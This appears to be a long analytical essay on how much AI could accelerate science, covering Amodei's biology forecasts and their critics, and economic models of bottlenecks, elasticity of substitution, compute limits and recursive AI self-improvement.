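Amodei finds it implausible that such a system would transform the world within days, because hardware takes time to build and experiments take time to run, even for geniuses. People who expect this think the system would keep building better versions of itself and solve every problem almost at once. He finds it just as implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little. He can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very capable people would make much faster progress, especially if they could act in the world as well as analyse it. People who hold this second view think that a lack of data, or society itself, already tightly limits progress. Amodei says that the economist Tyler Cowen and the writer Matt Yglesias have raised this as a serious concern, though he doubts that they fully believe it.

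To judge where the truth lies between these extremes, Amodei borrows the idea of marginal returns from economics. The marginal return to an input is how much more you get by adding a little of it and leaving the other inputs alone. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains little from hiring another pilot. He suggests asking how much being smarter helps with a given task, and how soon, and he lists five things that can limit the benefit.

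1. The speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and each experiment often builds on the last. A project such as developing a cancer cure may therefore have a minimum length that no amount of intelligence can reduce.
2. Need for data. Particle physicists have plenty of ingenious theories but too little data from accelerators to choose between them. Superintelligent physicists might not do much better, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
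3. Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast grew tenfold every year, measurements a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only three years.
4. Constraints from humans. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fears have held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even lifts. He also has in mind limits that are worth keeping, since a well-behaved AI would not break the law or harm people to finish sooner.
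5. Physical laws. Nothing travels faster than light, and erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy.

Only the physical laws are absolute. Amodei expects intelligence to provide ways round the other limits over time, though never to remove them completely. Biologists might learn from cells in a dish what they now have to learn from live animals, physicists might get a bigger accelerator, and governments might simplify clinical trials. In the formula for a project with slow steps, better thinking would then gradually shorten the physical and institutional steps too, raising the maximum overall speed-up. It is hard to know how quickly this would happen.

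Amodei also uses these limits to explain why he expects less than Good did from AI that improves AI. He thinks such self-improvement will probably happen, but that by then something other than intelligence will be limiting progress in science outside AI.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, describes one case in which the growth of machine intelligence would barely accelerate. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after a time T it has grown roughly like T log T, only slightly faster than a straight line. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns of this kind, as chess does. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects that such arguments leave out the extra resources an AI could use and the large gains that a small advantage in intelligence can bring. Amodei's case doesn't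 depend on who is right, because his limits would apply even to machines that kept getting smarter quickly.

### The argument from a few major discoveries

Many biologists have doubted that AI can do much for their field, arguing that it can analyse data but can't produce more or better data. Amodei thinks they have the wrong kind of AI in mind. He means a virtual biologist that designs experiments, tells people or robots to run them and invents new ways of measuring things.

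His argument for a tenfold speed-up starts from the claim that a tiny number of discoveries drive most progress in biology. He guesses that there is about one such discovery a year and that together they account for more than half of all progress. Most are tools for measuring living things or changing them precisely. His examples include CRISPR, better microscopes, genome sequencing, mRNA vaccines and CAR-T therapy, in which a patient's immune cells are removed and reprogrammed to attack a cancer. He thinks these tools matter so much because they help researchers get past the complexity and lack of data that slow the rest of biology.

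He then concludes that a shortage of talent has kept such discoveries down to one a year. A very small number of researchers make them, often the same people several times, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries also came years later than they could have. By his account, CRISPR had been known as part of the bacterial immune system since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for people to realise that they could use it for general gene editing. The successful projects were often cheap, or were afterthoughts that nobody had considered promising.

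Many of these discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could work on many at once. Amodei believes that hundreds could be made by better connecting what biologists already know. He therefore guesses that powerful AI could make discoveries at least ten times as fast, which would fit the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten years. MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar figure, a century of progress in a decade, but they get it from a growth equation rather than from the history of one field.

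Amodei is very sceptical that AI could produce 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten, even though that is at least as fast on average. His reason is that experiments take time, and researchers have to repeat them a certain number of times to learn what they can't work out by logic. If one round of experiments takes a year, a single year allows only one round, however many laboratories there are. A decade allows ten rounds, each of which can use the results of the last, with many projects running side by side.

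### How well the argument holds up

Repeated success by the same few people is evidence against pure chance. But a scientist who makes one major discovery usually gets more money, better students and better instruments, which make a second discovery more likely even if the scientist is no more able than others. Amodei also looks only at people who succeeded. Many equally capable researchers may have chosen a different problem and found nothing. He would need to compare scientists of similar ability who had different resources to tell talent from luck and advantage, and he doesn't.

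CRISPR's use may have been discovered late because nobody made the connection, or because nobody could have made it much earlier. Even after researchers knew that bacteria had this component, they needed experiments and tools to find out how it works and how to control it. Genome sequencing, which is on Amodei's own list, was becoming affordable during those years. According to Niko McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress*, the price of sequencing a human genome fell from $100 million in 2001 to $700 in 2021. Amodei himself quotes the biologist Sydney Brenner, who thought that progress depends on new techniques, new discoveries and new ideas, "probably in that order". To show that only an idea was missing, Amodei would have to count the delay from when the necessary tools and results existed, which may be much later than the 1980s.

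He adds that a lack of support from other scientists often delays promising work for years, and cites the inventor of mRNA vaccines as an example. This seems to be evidence for a different bottleneck, since the inventor already had the talent and the idea but lacked recognition and money. A million extra researchers with good ideas would run into the same problem, unless AI also became better than today's scientists at judging which ideas deserve support.

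Cheap successes suggest that ingenuity matters more than money, but we would need to know how many cheap projects failed. Some of the tools on his list were also expensive to develop. McCarty notes that the US Department of Energy and the National Institutes of Health began a 15-year plan to map the human genome in 1990. Later researchers with small budgets could use the results without paying for them.

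There is also a gap between ten times as many major discoveries and ten times as much progress. If major discoveries account for half of progress and everything else continues at today's pace, the total is

$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 1 = 5.5$$

times the present rate. Ten years would then bring 55 years of progress and five years would bring about 27. Amodei's reply is that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the major discoveries. But a lot of it follows slowly. He says himself that CRISPR has needed constant improvement to make fewer mistakes and reach particular types of cell, all of which is necessary before doctors can use it safely. Even if AI does make major discoveries ten times as fast, the bottom of his range is easier to defend than the top.

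Amodei's basic claim remains plausible despite these points, because it would be surprising if adding talented people led to no more discoveries. But the figure of ten has little support. Amodei himself calls his figures guesses, and says that his list of what medicine might achieve doesn't come from any rigorous method.

One item on that list is more ambitious than the trend he cites supports. He notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human science is already on course to eliminate most cancer this century. A hundred years at that rate would reduce the death rate by 87%. The reduction of 95% or more that he considers possible would take almost 150 years, so compressing a century of progress into a decade would not be enough.

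### Why he thinks clinical trials could be quick

Amodei agrees that bureaucracy slows down clinical trials, but he thinks much of the delay occurs because most drugs barely work. The average new cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge trials to find out whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients needed to detect an effect falls roughly with the square of the effect's size. All else being equal, a drug that works five times as well needs a trial one twenty-fifth as large. Regulators also have faster procedures for drugs that clearly work, as they showed with the COVID vaccines.

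He thinks a drug could get from start to finish in about a year under these conditions. It would fit his forecast if companies tested many drugs in parallel and needed only a few attempts at each problem. Better cell and animal models, or simulations, might reduce the number of attempts further. He also points out that medicines usually reach patients once they are developed, which isn't true of every technology.

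This argument is strong for diseases in which a good drug works quickly. It is weaker when the benefit takes years to appear, because a larger effect reduces the number of patients a trial needs but doesn't always shorten the wait. To test whether a drug prevents Alzheimer's disease twenty years later, researchers have to follow people for that long or rely on an earlier sign, such as a blood test, that may be misleading. Amodei acknowledges in a note that researchers might double the human lifespan within five to ten years without yet knowing that they had done it. His argument also assumes that AI will find drugs with much larger effects than today's, but whether such drugs exist for a particular disease depends on biology as well as on intelligence.

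### Replies from both sides

McCarty shares Amodei's hopes but thinks many of biology's bottlenecks are biophysical rather than computational. Biologists can't reliably predict whether a plant gene will produce a working protein in the bacterium *E. coli*, so they have to try it. Copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week. *E. coli* is the most studied microbe, yet biologists still don't know what hundreds of its roughly 4,400 protein-coding genes do. When scientists deleted an important gene called Akt1 in mice, about 40% died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal.

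McCarty concludes that biologists first need faster experiments and better data, because tools like CRISPR come from a deeper understanding of cells. Without those data, he doubts that even a superintelligence could reach its full potential in biology. He also quotes Sam Rodriques, who runs the research organisation FutureHouse. Rodriques's laboratory spent six months investigating a failing project before finding that a chemical from a rubber gasket was interfering with a reaction. To find the cause, a robot would have had to notice an oily residue in the dish that nobody would have told it to look for.

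Amodei and McCarty disagree only in part, since Amodei already lists slow experiments and poor data among the limits. He expects AI to invent the missing tools, while McCarty emphasises how much laboratory work has to come first. McCarty calls this a chicken-and-egg problem, because better experiments will also need machine learning. His examples suggest that a virtual biologist's first few years could be slow, though they don't show that it would fail. A slow start would matter because Amodei's forecast covers only five to ten years.

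*Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario*, a short response on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, predicts slower progress for a different reason. It argues that human imperfections and today's institutions and laws are bigger obstacles than Amodei believes. The post gives no figures, but it identifies a weak point in his argument. Amodei relies on medicine, where people usually adopt new products, and other technologies could meet much more resistance.

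Readers who expect faster change object that Amodei never explains why the limits should last so long. He describes machines somewhat smarter than the best human scientists and more or less leaves them at that level for five to ten years, though they might become far more capable and numerous in that time. If intelligence can find ways round a limit, more intelligence should find them sooner. His own account of biology seems to support this objection, because if the greatest discoveries are tools that get round complexity and missing data, AI might invent similar tools for speeding up experiments in general, such as robots that do all the laboratory work.

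Amodei can answer that experiments have a minimum delay and that intelligence has diminishing returns. These are good reasons to expect some limit, but he never estimates how many rounds of experiments a typical discovery needs or how short each round could become. Without those numbers, it is hard to justify ten years rather than three or thirty. The objectors don't have the numbers either. Nobody has shown that the limits are permanent, but machines may still be unable to remove them in a year. Amodei also remarks that his pace is probably close to the most that society could absorb without extreme turbulence, which is a reason to want slower change but not evidence that change will be slow.

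### What he has said since

In January 2026, Amodei published an essay about the dangers of AI, which Kahn (2026) discusses in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*. Soon afterwards, he was still defending the middle position on speed in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, where he describes a world in which things are "extremely fast, but not instant". He puts the chance of a country of geniuses in a datacenter within ten years at 90%, and has a hunch that it will take only one to three. Even then, he says, somebody would have to manufacture each cure, get it through the regulators and deliver it. The polio vaccine has existed for about fifty years, and health workers are still trying to eradicate the disease in remote places.

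Amodei also told Patel that he is very confident AI will handle tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as writing code, and slightly less confident about tasks whose results are not, such as making a fundamental discovery like CRISPR. He is almost certain that AI will make such discoveries too, because skills that models learn on verifiable tasks already carry over to others. But the argument in *Machines of Loving Grace* depends on these discoveries. If AI became superb at everything else, it could still do a great deal of useful biology, but there would be little reason to expect ten times as many discoveries like CRISPR.

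Amodei's view of regulation has become gloomier. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and that AI will "jam or overload" the system unless governments reform it. He wants regulators to decide now what evidence they would need before accepting simulations in place of some tests, and to make more use of surrogate endpoints, which are early measurements that stand in for the outcome patients care about. At the present pace, a drug that entered the process in 2028 would reach patients in 2035 or 2036. A decade would then have room for only one generation of drugs, leaving researchers no time to use what they learned from it to make a second. The forecast therefore depends on reform, or on drugs so good that they qualify for faster approval.

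He has meanwhile sounded more confident in his public predictions. In September 2026, he said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years (Mion, 2026, *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade*). The same article describes a molecular machine that Claude discovered, which might be a new mechanism for editing genes.

In a video for investors that Anthropic released in November, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade. Financial Express, in *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*, notes that the company was about to sell some 800 million shares at $70 to $78 each to raise around $60 billion. The timeline is no bolder than in the 2024 essay, where he imagined such results in seven to twelve years if powerful AI came early. But the claim is stronger,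 because in the essay he also expected some rare cancers to persist and thought that existing damage from Alzheimer's might be very hard to reverse.

Drug developers are much less optimistic. In NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer’s To Be Cured In 10 Years?*, Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called predictions of this kind "complete BS" and said that none of about 50 AI companies, whose work covered 10,000 compounds, had independently produced a working drug. This is a serious objection to claims about existing tools, but a weaker one to Amodei's forecast, which is about machines that can do a biologist's whole job. Amodei told Patel that nobody had built such machines yet.

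## The economists' view that the hardest step to automate sets the pace

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation for research effort, more thinking can always make up for a lack of laboratories. Many growth economists doubt that research works this way. But Agrawal, McHale and Oettl describe the profession as far from a consensus on how AI will affect growth.

The doubts go back to William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast-rising productivity often shrink as a share of the economy. Machines have made food much cheaper to produce, for example, but people don't eat ten times as much. They spend the savings on other things, including many services whose productivity rises slowly. Those services then make up more of the economy and have more influence on its overall growth rate. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

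Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that growth may depend less on what we do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and that this can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates the production of ideas. The ten-year project in the first section is a small-scale example: as thinking got faster, experiments took up a growing share of the project's time.

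### How well thought can replace experiment

The strength of the effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well one input can replace another. If experiments become 1% more expensive relative to thought and laboratories respond by using 2% more thought per experiment, the elasticity is 2. If they use only 0.5% more, it is 0.5.

Let T be the amount of thought and E the amount of experiment, each measured so that today's amount is one, and give them equal weight. With a constant elasticity σ, research output Y is

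$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\,T^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

If thought increases tenfold while experiments stay the same, then at an elasticity of 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or 1.8 times its old level. More thought shrinks the 0.05 towards zero but leaves the 0.5 unchanged, so output can never reach twice its old level. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(T × E), and the same tenfold increase raises output to 3.2 times its old level. At an elasticity of 2, it raises output to 4.3 times.

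| Thought multiplied by | Output at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| any number, however large | never above 2 | no limit | no limit |

The speed-up formula for a project with slow steps is the case where the elasticity is 0.5. If thought has weight p, experiment has weight 1 − p, ρ is −1, and thought becomes s times as fast, then output is 1/((1 − p) + p/s), which is the earlier formula. MacAskill and Moorhouse's equation is the case where the elasticity is one, which is why it has no ceiling.

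Any elasticity below one produces a ceiling, but the ceiling may be too high to matter. With equal weights, it is 2 at an elasticity of 0.5, 4 at two-thirds and 512 at 0.9. A sceptic therefore has to show that thought and experiment are quite poor substitutes, with an elasticity well below one.

### What the models assume and find

Aghion and colleagues model the economy as many tasks with an elasticity of substitution below one, meaning that more of one task can't easily make up for less of another. Machines do the automated tasks and people do the rest. Automating another task increases the machines' share of the economy, but as machines multiply, what they make gets cheaper, which reduces that share. In one example, machines take over the same fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Almost all tasks are eventually automated, yet the economy grows at a steady rate because output depends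 on the few tasks that people still do.

One argument for an elasticity below one is historical. In an older model by the economist Joseph Zeira, the elasticity is exactly one, and long-run growth equals the rate of technical progress divided by the share of tasks that people still do. If machines went from doing a third of all tasks to two-thirds, growth would double. Automation has continued since the Industrial Revolution, but growth in the United States was fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Weak links would explain that, but so would another account that Aghion and colleagues mention, in which people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. The evidence also comes from making goods and services, and research could be different.

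Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, examines how bottlenecks affect a laboratory with a fixed budget. In his model, the effect of AI depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how good it is at them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress. He counts AI, microscopes and particle accelerators all as machines, and assumes that a laboratory uses a machine for a task only when it is cheaper than a person.

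His main result answers Amodei's question about how much being smarter helps. In the short run, the gain from slightly better machines is proportional to their share of research spending. If machines account for 20% of a laboratory's spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by about 0.2%. That share rises when machines learn new tasks and falls when they only get better at the tasks they already do.

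Suppose machines can do half the tasks and the elasticity is 0.5. If they cost as much as people for the same work, they account for half of the spending. If they are a hundred times as cost-effective, their share falls to 9% under Jones's formula, so improving them further achieves very little. The laboratory would make progress 3.3 times as fast as it would without machines, and could never be more than four times as fast, however much the machines improved.

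The elasticity is the same, but the ceiling is four instead of the table's ceiling of two because the laboratory moves the money it saves to the tasks that only people can do, and each of those gets twice as much labour. If machines could do 90% of the tasks, the ceiling would be a hundred. But moving the money helps only where more staff can speed up the remaining work, as they can with reviewing papers or repairing robots but not with growing yeast.

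*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes two recent papers on how weak links affect growth in the whole economy. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones, a co-author of the 2017 paper, and Christopher Tonetti let machines take over tasks in producing both goods and ideas. They also set the elasticity below one, and find that people hold growth back because they improve only slowly at the tasks left to them. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones uses weak links to explain why automating the production of both goods and ideas need not bring the acceleration one might expect.

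Bazzichi and colleagues add a limit that comes from competition. A firm that makes a radical discovery profits from it until a rival finds something better. AI makes radical discoveries easier, but it also helps the rivals, so the profits don't last as long. In their model, under certain conditions, a little automation leads firms to try bolder ideas, but a lot leads them back to small improvements. Discoveries may still come faster overall.

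### The reply that automation can outrun the bottleneck

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), Tom Davidson and three colleagues dispute this conclusion. They allow for bottlenecks but, according to Bazzichi and colleagues, find that growth can still become explosive if machines take over new tasks fast enough.

The ceiling in these models depends on the share of tasks left to people. At an elasticity of 0.5, halving that share quadruples the ceiling, because the same people can concentrate on half as many tasks. If the share keeps halving, the ceiling keeps rising, so no single ceiling limits growth for long.

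Both sides therefore accept an elasticity below one. They make different assumptions about how fast the share of tasks left to people shrinks as technology improves. In the example from Aghion and colleagues, this share shrinks by the same fraction each year, whatever happens to technology, and growth is steady. For growth to run away, better technology must bring more automation, enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

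Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, states a condition of this kind for AI research. Let μ be the percentage by which the share of tasks left to people shrinks when technology improves by 1%. With λ for researchers getting in each other's way and β for ideas getting harder to find, as in the idea production function, the condition is

$$\lambda\,\mu > (1-\sigma)\,\beta$$

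With the values that MacAskill and Moorhouse use for technology in general (λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4), the share of tasks left to people has to fall by a fifth every time technology doubles if the elasticity is 0.9. At an elasticity of 0.5, it has to fall by about two-thirds, and if the inputs can't replace each other at all, by nearly nine-tenths. Runaway growth is therefore still possible at a low elasticity, but automation has to be much faster.

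This seems a good reply to anyone who infers from the elasticity alone that growth can't explode, but it requires the share of tasks left to people to keep shrinking towards zero. If 2% of research tasks could never be automated, the ceiling would eventually stop rising, though at an elasticity of 0.5 it would by then be 2,500 times what people could do without machines. The reply also applies only to tasks that are slow because people do them, which excludes tasks such as growing yeast.

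### Computing power as the bottleneck in AI research

If thought can replace experiment in any field, it should be able to do so in AI research, because the experiments there are computations. To test an idea, a researcher typically changes the program that trains a model, trains one (often a small one), and checks how well it does.

The experiments still need chips, which are scarce. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments, and 10% to the final training of models it released. A million machine researchers sharing those chips might spend most of their time waiting for them, or they might find ways to learn as much from far fewer and smaller experiments.

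In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how readily laboratories substitute computing power and researchers for each other, using changes in the price of computing power relative to researchers' pay. Their estimates range from no substitution to easy substitution. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

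Nobody knows whether experiments have to grow along with the models. If tests on small models reliably show what will work on large ones, a laboratory can run more tests as it buys more chips. But if the test model has to be nearly as large as the final one, a laboratory with ten times the chips may be able to run no more experiments than before.

A shortage of computing power could also slow progress by limiting the size of training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older designs of AI model with and without particular innovations to measure how much each contributed. According to Tadepalli, the innovations accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run contributed 2,700-fold, leaving a gain of only about 2.6-fold that would have come at any size. This suggests that a laboratory that found much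 better methods but never got more chips might not gain much from them.

Cunningham and colleagues offer another explanation for the same result. Researchers may have found methods that suit large computers because they expected to have large computers. If the supply of chips had stopped growing, they would have had a reason to look for other methods and might have found them, but we can't tell from the historical data what those methods would have been.

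### Whether the feedback loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep speeding up with no additional chips or human researchers. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if making algorithms 1% more efficient lets the resulting models improve the algorithms by more than another 1%.

They write the condition as a product of three numbers:

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

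The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They set it at one because, by the estimates they use, both have roughly tripled each year. The last number, ε with the subscripts C and A, is how much capability rises when algorithms get more efficient. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and get 6.5, which means that algorithms must become about 15% more efficient to raise the index by one point.

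The middle number is how much research effort each extra point of capability adds, and Cunningham and colleagues say there is almost no direct evidence for it. But the other two numbers determine how large it must be for the loop to sustain itself. If a point takes 15% better algorithms, it must also add at least 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have had to make Anthropic's research at least 15% more productive.

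They then roughly estimate the actual productivity gain per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Engineers at Anthropic more recently reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% a point, which is below the threshold. Research would have had to become roughly ten times as productive over those 16 points to reach it.

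Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that this calculation is fragile, and it could be wrong in either direction. They list estimates of algorithmic progress as high as tenfold a year. At that rate, rather than threefold, the threshold falls to about 7% and the loop would already sustain itself. The gain per point may also have risen recently, which an average over 16 points would not show. If the first eight points added nothing and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the current figure would be 19% a point.

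There are also good reasons to think 9% is too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes engineers' productivity rather than total research effort. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training models. If people's work counts for a third of research effort and the elasticity is one, making people four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or 3% a point. Their conclusion that the loop isn't yet strong enough seems more likely than not, but I would not put much weight on the distance from the threshold.

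The fourfold figure comes from a survey of a company's staff about the company's own product. Most of the other measurements are also self-reported, and Cunningham and colleagues collect several of them.

| Who reports it | What they report |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, survey of its staff | Claude makes them about 4 times as productive |
| Anthropic, company records | Engineers added about 8 times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
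| Anthropic, its own comparison | Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025 |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | The share of research computing that goes on AI coding inside the company grew 100-fold in six months |
| Technical workers, surveyed by the evaluation group METR | AI makes them 1.4 to 2 times as productive |

All these figures suggest that AI research is speeding up, but none measures by how much. Engineers can add eight times as much code without making eight times as many useful discoveries. OpenAI's figure measures an input, so it mainly shows that the company thinks AI coding is worth the chips. People may also misjudge how much a tool helps them. In early 2025, METR ran an experiment with experienced open-source programmers and found that AI tools made them less productive. The tools have improved a great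 deal since then, so the result is better evidence that experiments are needed than that today's models slow programmers down.

Even a loop that sustains itself for a while may stall. Suppose training a model needs two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI improves only one of them. Reducing that process's compute to zero would double overall efficiency, and then the gains would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less in designing new kinds of model. For the same reason, AI could get much better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the other work people want from it.

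More capable AI also earns more revenue, which buys more chips and data, creating a further feedback loop. Davidson and colleagues show how to combine several such loops, and growth accelerates if their combined feedback is more than one for one. Cunningham and colleagues leave the revenue loop out of their calculation because it is slower. It could relieve the shortage of chips, but it depends on people accepting more data centres. In the first three months of 2026, local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States.

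### Doing more tasks and doing them more cheaply

Tadepalli objects to measuring AI researchers on a single scale. If research effort is just a quantity, then enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from efficiency, how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

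In his model, progress keeps accelerating only if AI's capability and efficiency both improve fast enough. Efficiency alone leads to Baumol's problem, in which AI does its own tasks ever more cheaply but the tasks that only people can do still limit progress. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more and more tasks, because the number of AIs doing research stays fixed without the growth that efficiency provides.

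He estimates AI capability using METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. A task's length is the time it takes a skilled person. He assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer, and that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's test tasks. Under these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work still left to people. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to better software rather than more computing power.

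He calculates a ratio for each condition, which has to be above one. The ratio for capability is 3.45. It would still be about 1.35 if tasks couldn't replace one another at all, so in this case fast automation makes up for even the worst possible elasticity. The ratio for efficiency is only 1.07, because efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year while the number of researchers grew almost as fast.

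Both ratios are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from ranges supported by published estimates, both conditions held in 49% of the draws. He stresses that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the draws, and published estimates of how fast it grows differ more than tenfold.

The capability result depends heavily on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder to automate. A scientist may need only a minute to decide that a result looks wrong, but that decision may still be hard to automate. Tadepalli also acknowledges leaving out the computing power that experiments need. His 49% therefore covers whether AI could supply enough research labour, but not whether that labour would have enough chips.

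His result doesn't contradict that of Cunningham and colleagues. They estimate whether the loop is strong enough now, while his conditions describe whether progress would eventually accelerate if recent trends continued. A loop that is too weak today could still meet his conditions.

### What is known about the elasticity

Economists who model AI-driven growth usually set the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.67. According to Tadepalli, they draw on estimates of how well machines replace workers across whole economies. There is no strong reason to expect the same number for how well thought replaces experiment. For AI research, the most direct evidence in this debate comes from Whitfill and Wu, whose estimates are inconclusive.

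Better data might not settle the question either, because different elasticities give similar results when changes are small. If a laboratory doubles its thinking but runs the same experiments, output rises by 33% at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46% at an elasticity of 2. Research is so hard to measure that researchers could easily miss that difference. With a thousand times as much thought, however, output doubles at an elasticity of 0.5 and grows 266-fold at an elasticity of 2.

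The elasticity may also rise as machines improve. Laboratories have organised their work around scarce researchers, so nobody has had much reason to work out how to do science with almost unlimited thought and few experiments. Given time, they might find new ways to replace experiments. A more capable system might also learn more from each result, or recognise that an old experiment already answers a new question.

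But the easiest replacements probably come first. A laboratory can drop its badly designed experiments and then its redundant ones, leaving only those whose results nobody can work out in advance. The elasticity could then fall close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues say that the relation between people, AI and experiments depends on the returns to intelligence and on how AI differs from human researchers, and that both are poorly understood.

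They suggest some ways to learn more. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, using AI labour to keep the cost down. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, and both. The answers would apply only to the AI systems in use at the time, so the company would have to ask again as its systems improved.

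## The view that experiment and human judgement keep discovery slow

People who doubt that machines would speed science up very much usually give one of two reasons. Some think experiments limit the pace, because the only way to find out whether an idea about cells is true is to try it on cells. Others think science is short of judgement, which includes knowing which questions are worth asking, noticing that a result can't be right, and telling an explanation from a chance fit to the data. A chemist can expect machines to reason better than anyone but still spend most of their time waiting for reactions to finish, while a mathematician, who hardly ever waits for anything physical, may doubt that a machine would ask good questions.

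### Cheap ideas and slow tests

Google DeepMind, which builds AI systems for research, argues that experiments keep discovery slow. Its *Conjecture Machines* (2026), drawing on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, starts from the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists put forward conjectures and then try to refute them. It argues that AI agents, which plan a task and carry it out with software tools, have made conjectures plentiful and fairly cheap, but that refutation remains slow and costly because it still needs laboratories and institutions. An agent can propose a gene that might reverse ageing in cells, but it can't tell whether the gene does. In most disciplines, the company says, the gap between what agents propose and what scientists can test is widening.

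Google DeepMind has an interest in people believing that its products produce many good ideas. It has less reason to admit that those products leave the slowest part of the work undone, which makes the admission more credible. But the admission also serves the company's interests, because it is investing in automated laboratories and asking governments to pay for more places to test agents' ideas, which would make the agents more useful.

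It treats mathematics and computer science as exceptions, because a computer can check a formal proof or run a program. Even there, people may slow discovery. Thang Luong, who leads one of the company's mathematics projects, expects "proof indigestion", in which AI produces proofs faster than mathematicians can review them.

Elsewhere, testing is slow for several reasons, and robots help with only some of them. Robots can work at any hour, which removes the waiting between steps, but they can't speed up natural processes such as cell growth. Google DeepMind adds that automated laboratories suit only some fields, cost a lot to build and are at an early stage.

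Experiments also depend on the results of earlier experiments. Suppose a problem takes ten experiments in a row, each with two possible outcomes, and each outcome calls for a different next experiment. To save time, a laboratory could run every branch at once and discard the results it didn't need. That would take 1,023 experiments instead of ten, which cheap robots might manage. With ten possible outcomes at each stage, it would take more than a billion. This approach also works only if scientists can list the possible outcomes beforehand, which is hardest for the experiments they learn the most from.

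Existing data can't settle some questions, however long anyone thinks about them. The robot Adam had three candidate genes for a yeast enzyme. Each might or might not have encoded it, which made eight possibilities, and the evidence from similar sequences was compatible with all eight. A better program might have ranked the possibilities more sensibly, but only growing yeast could show which was right.

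Amodei lists much the same obstacles among his limiting factors. He disagrees with the sceptics mainly about how soon machines would find ways round them, a question on which drug research offers some evidence.

### Why drugs got more expensive to find while the tools got better

Between 1950 and 2010, the number of new drugs that American regulators approved per billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, halved about every nine years. By the end of that period, a billion dollars bought about a hundredth as many new drugs as at the start. Scannell gives the same figure in a later essay for the OECD. In a 2012 paper, which Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2* summarises, Jack Scannell and colleagues named the trend Eroom's law, which is Moore's law, about computer chips, with "Moore" spelt backwards.

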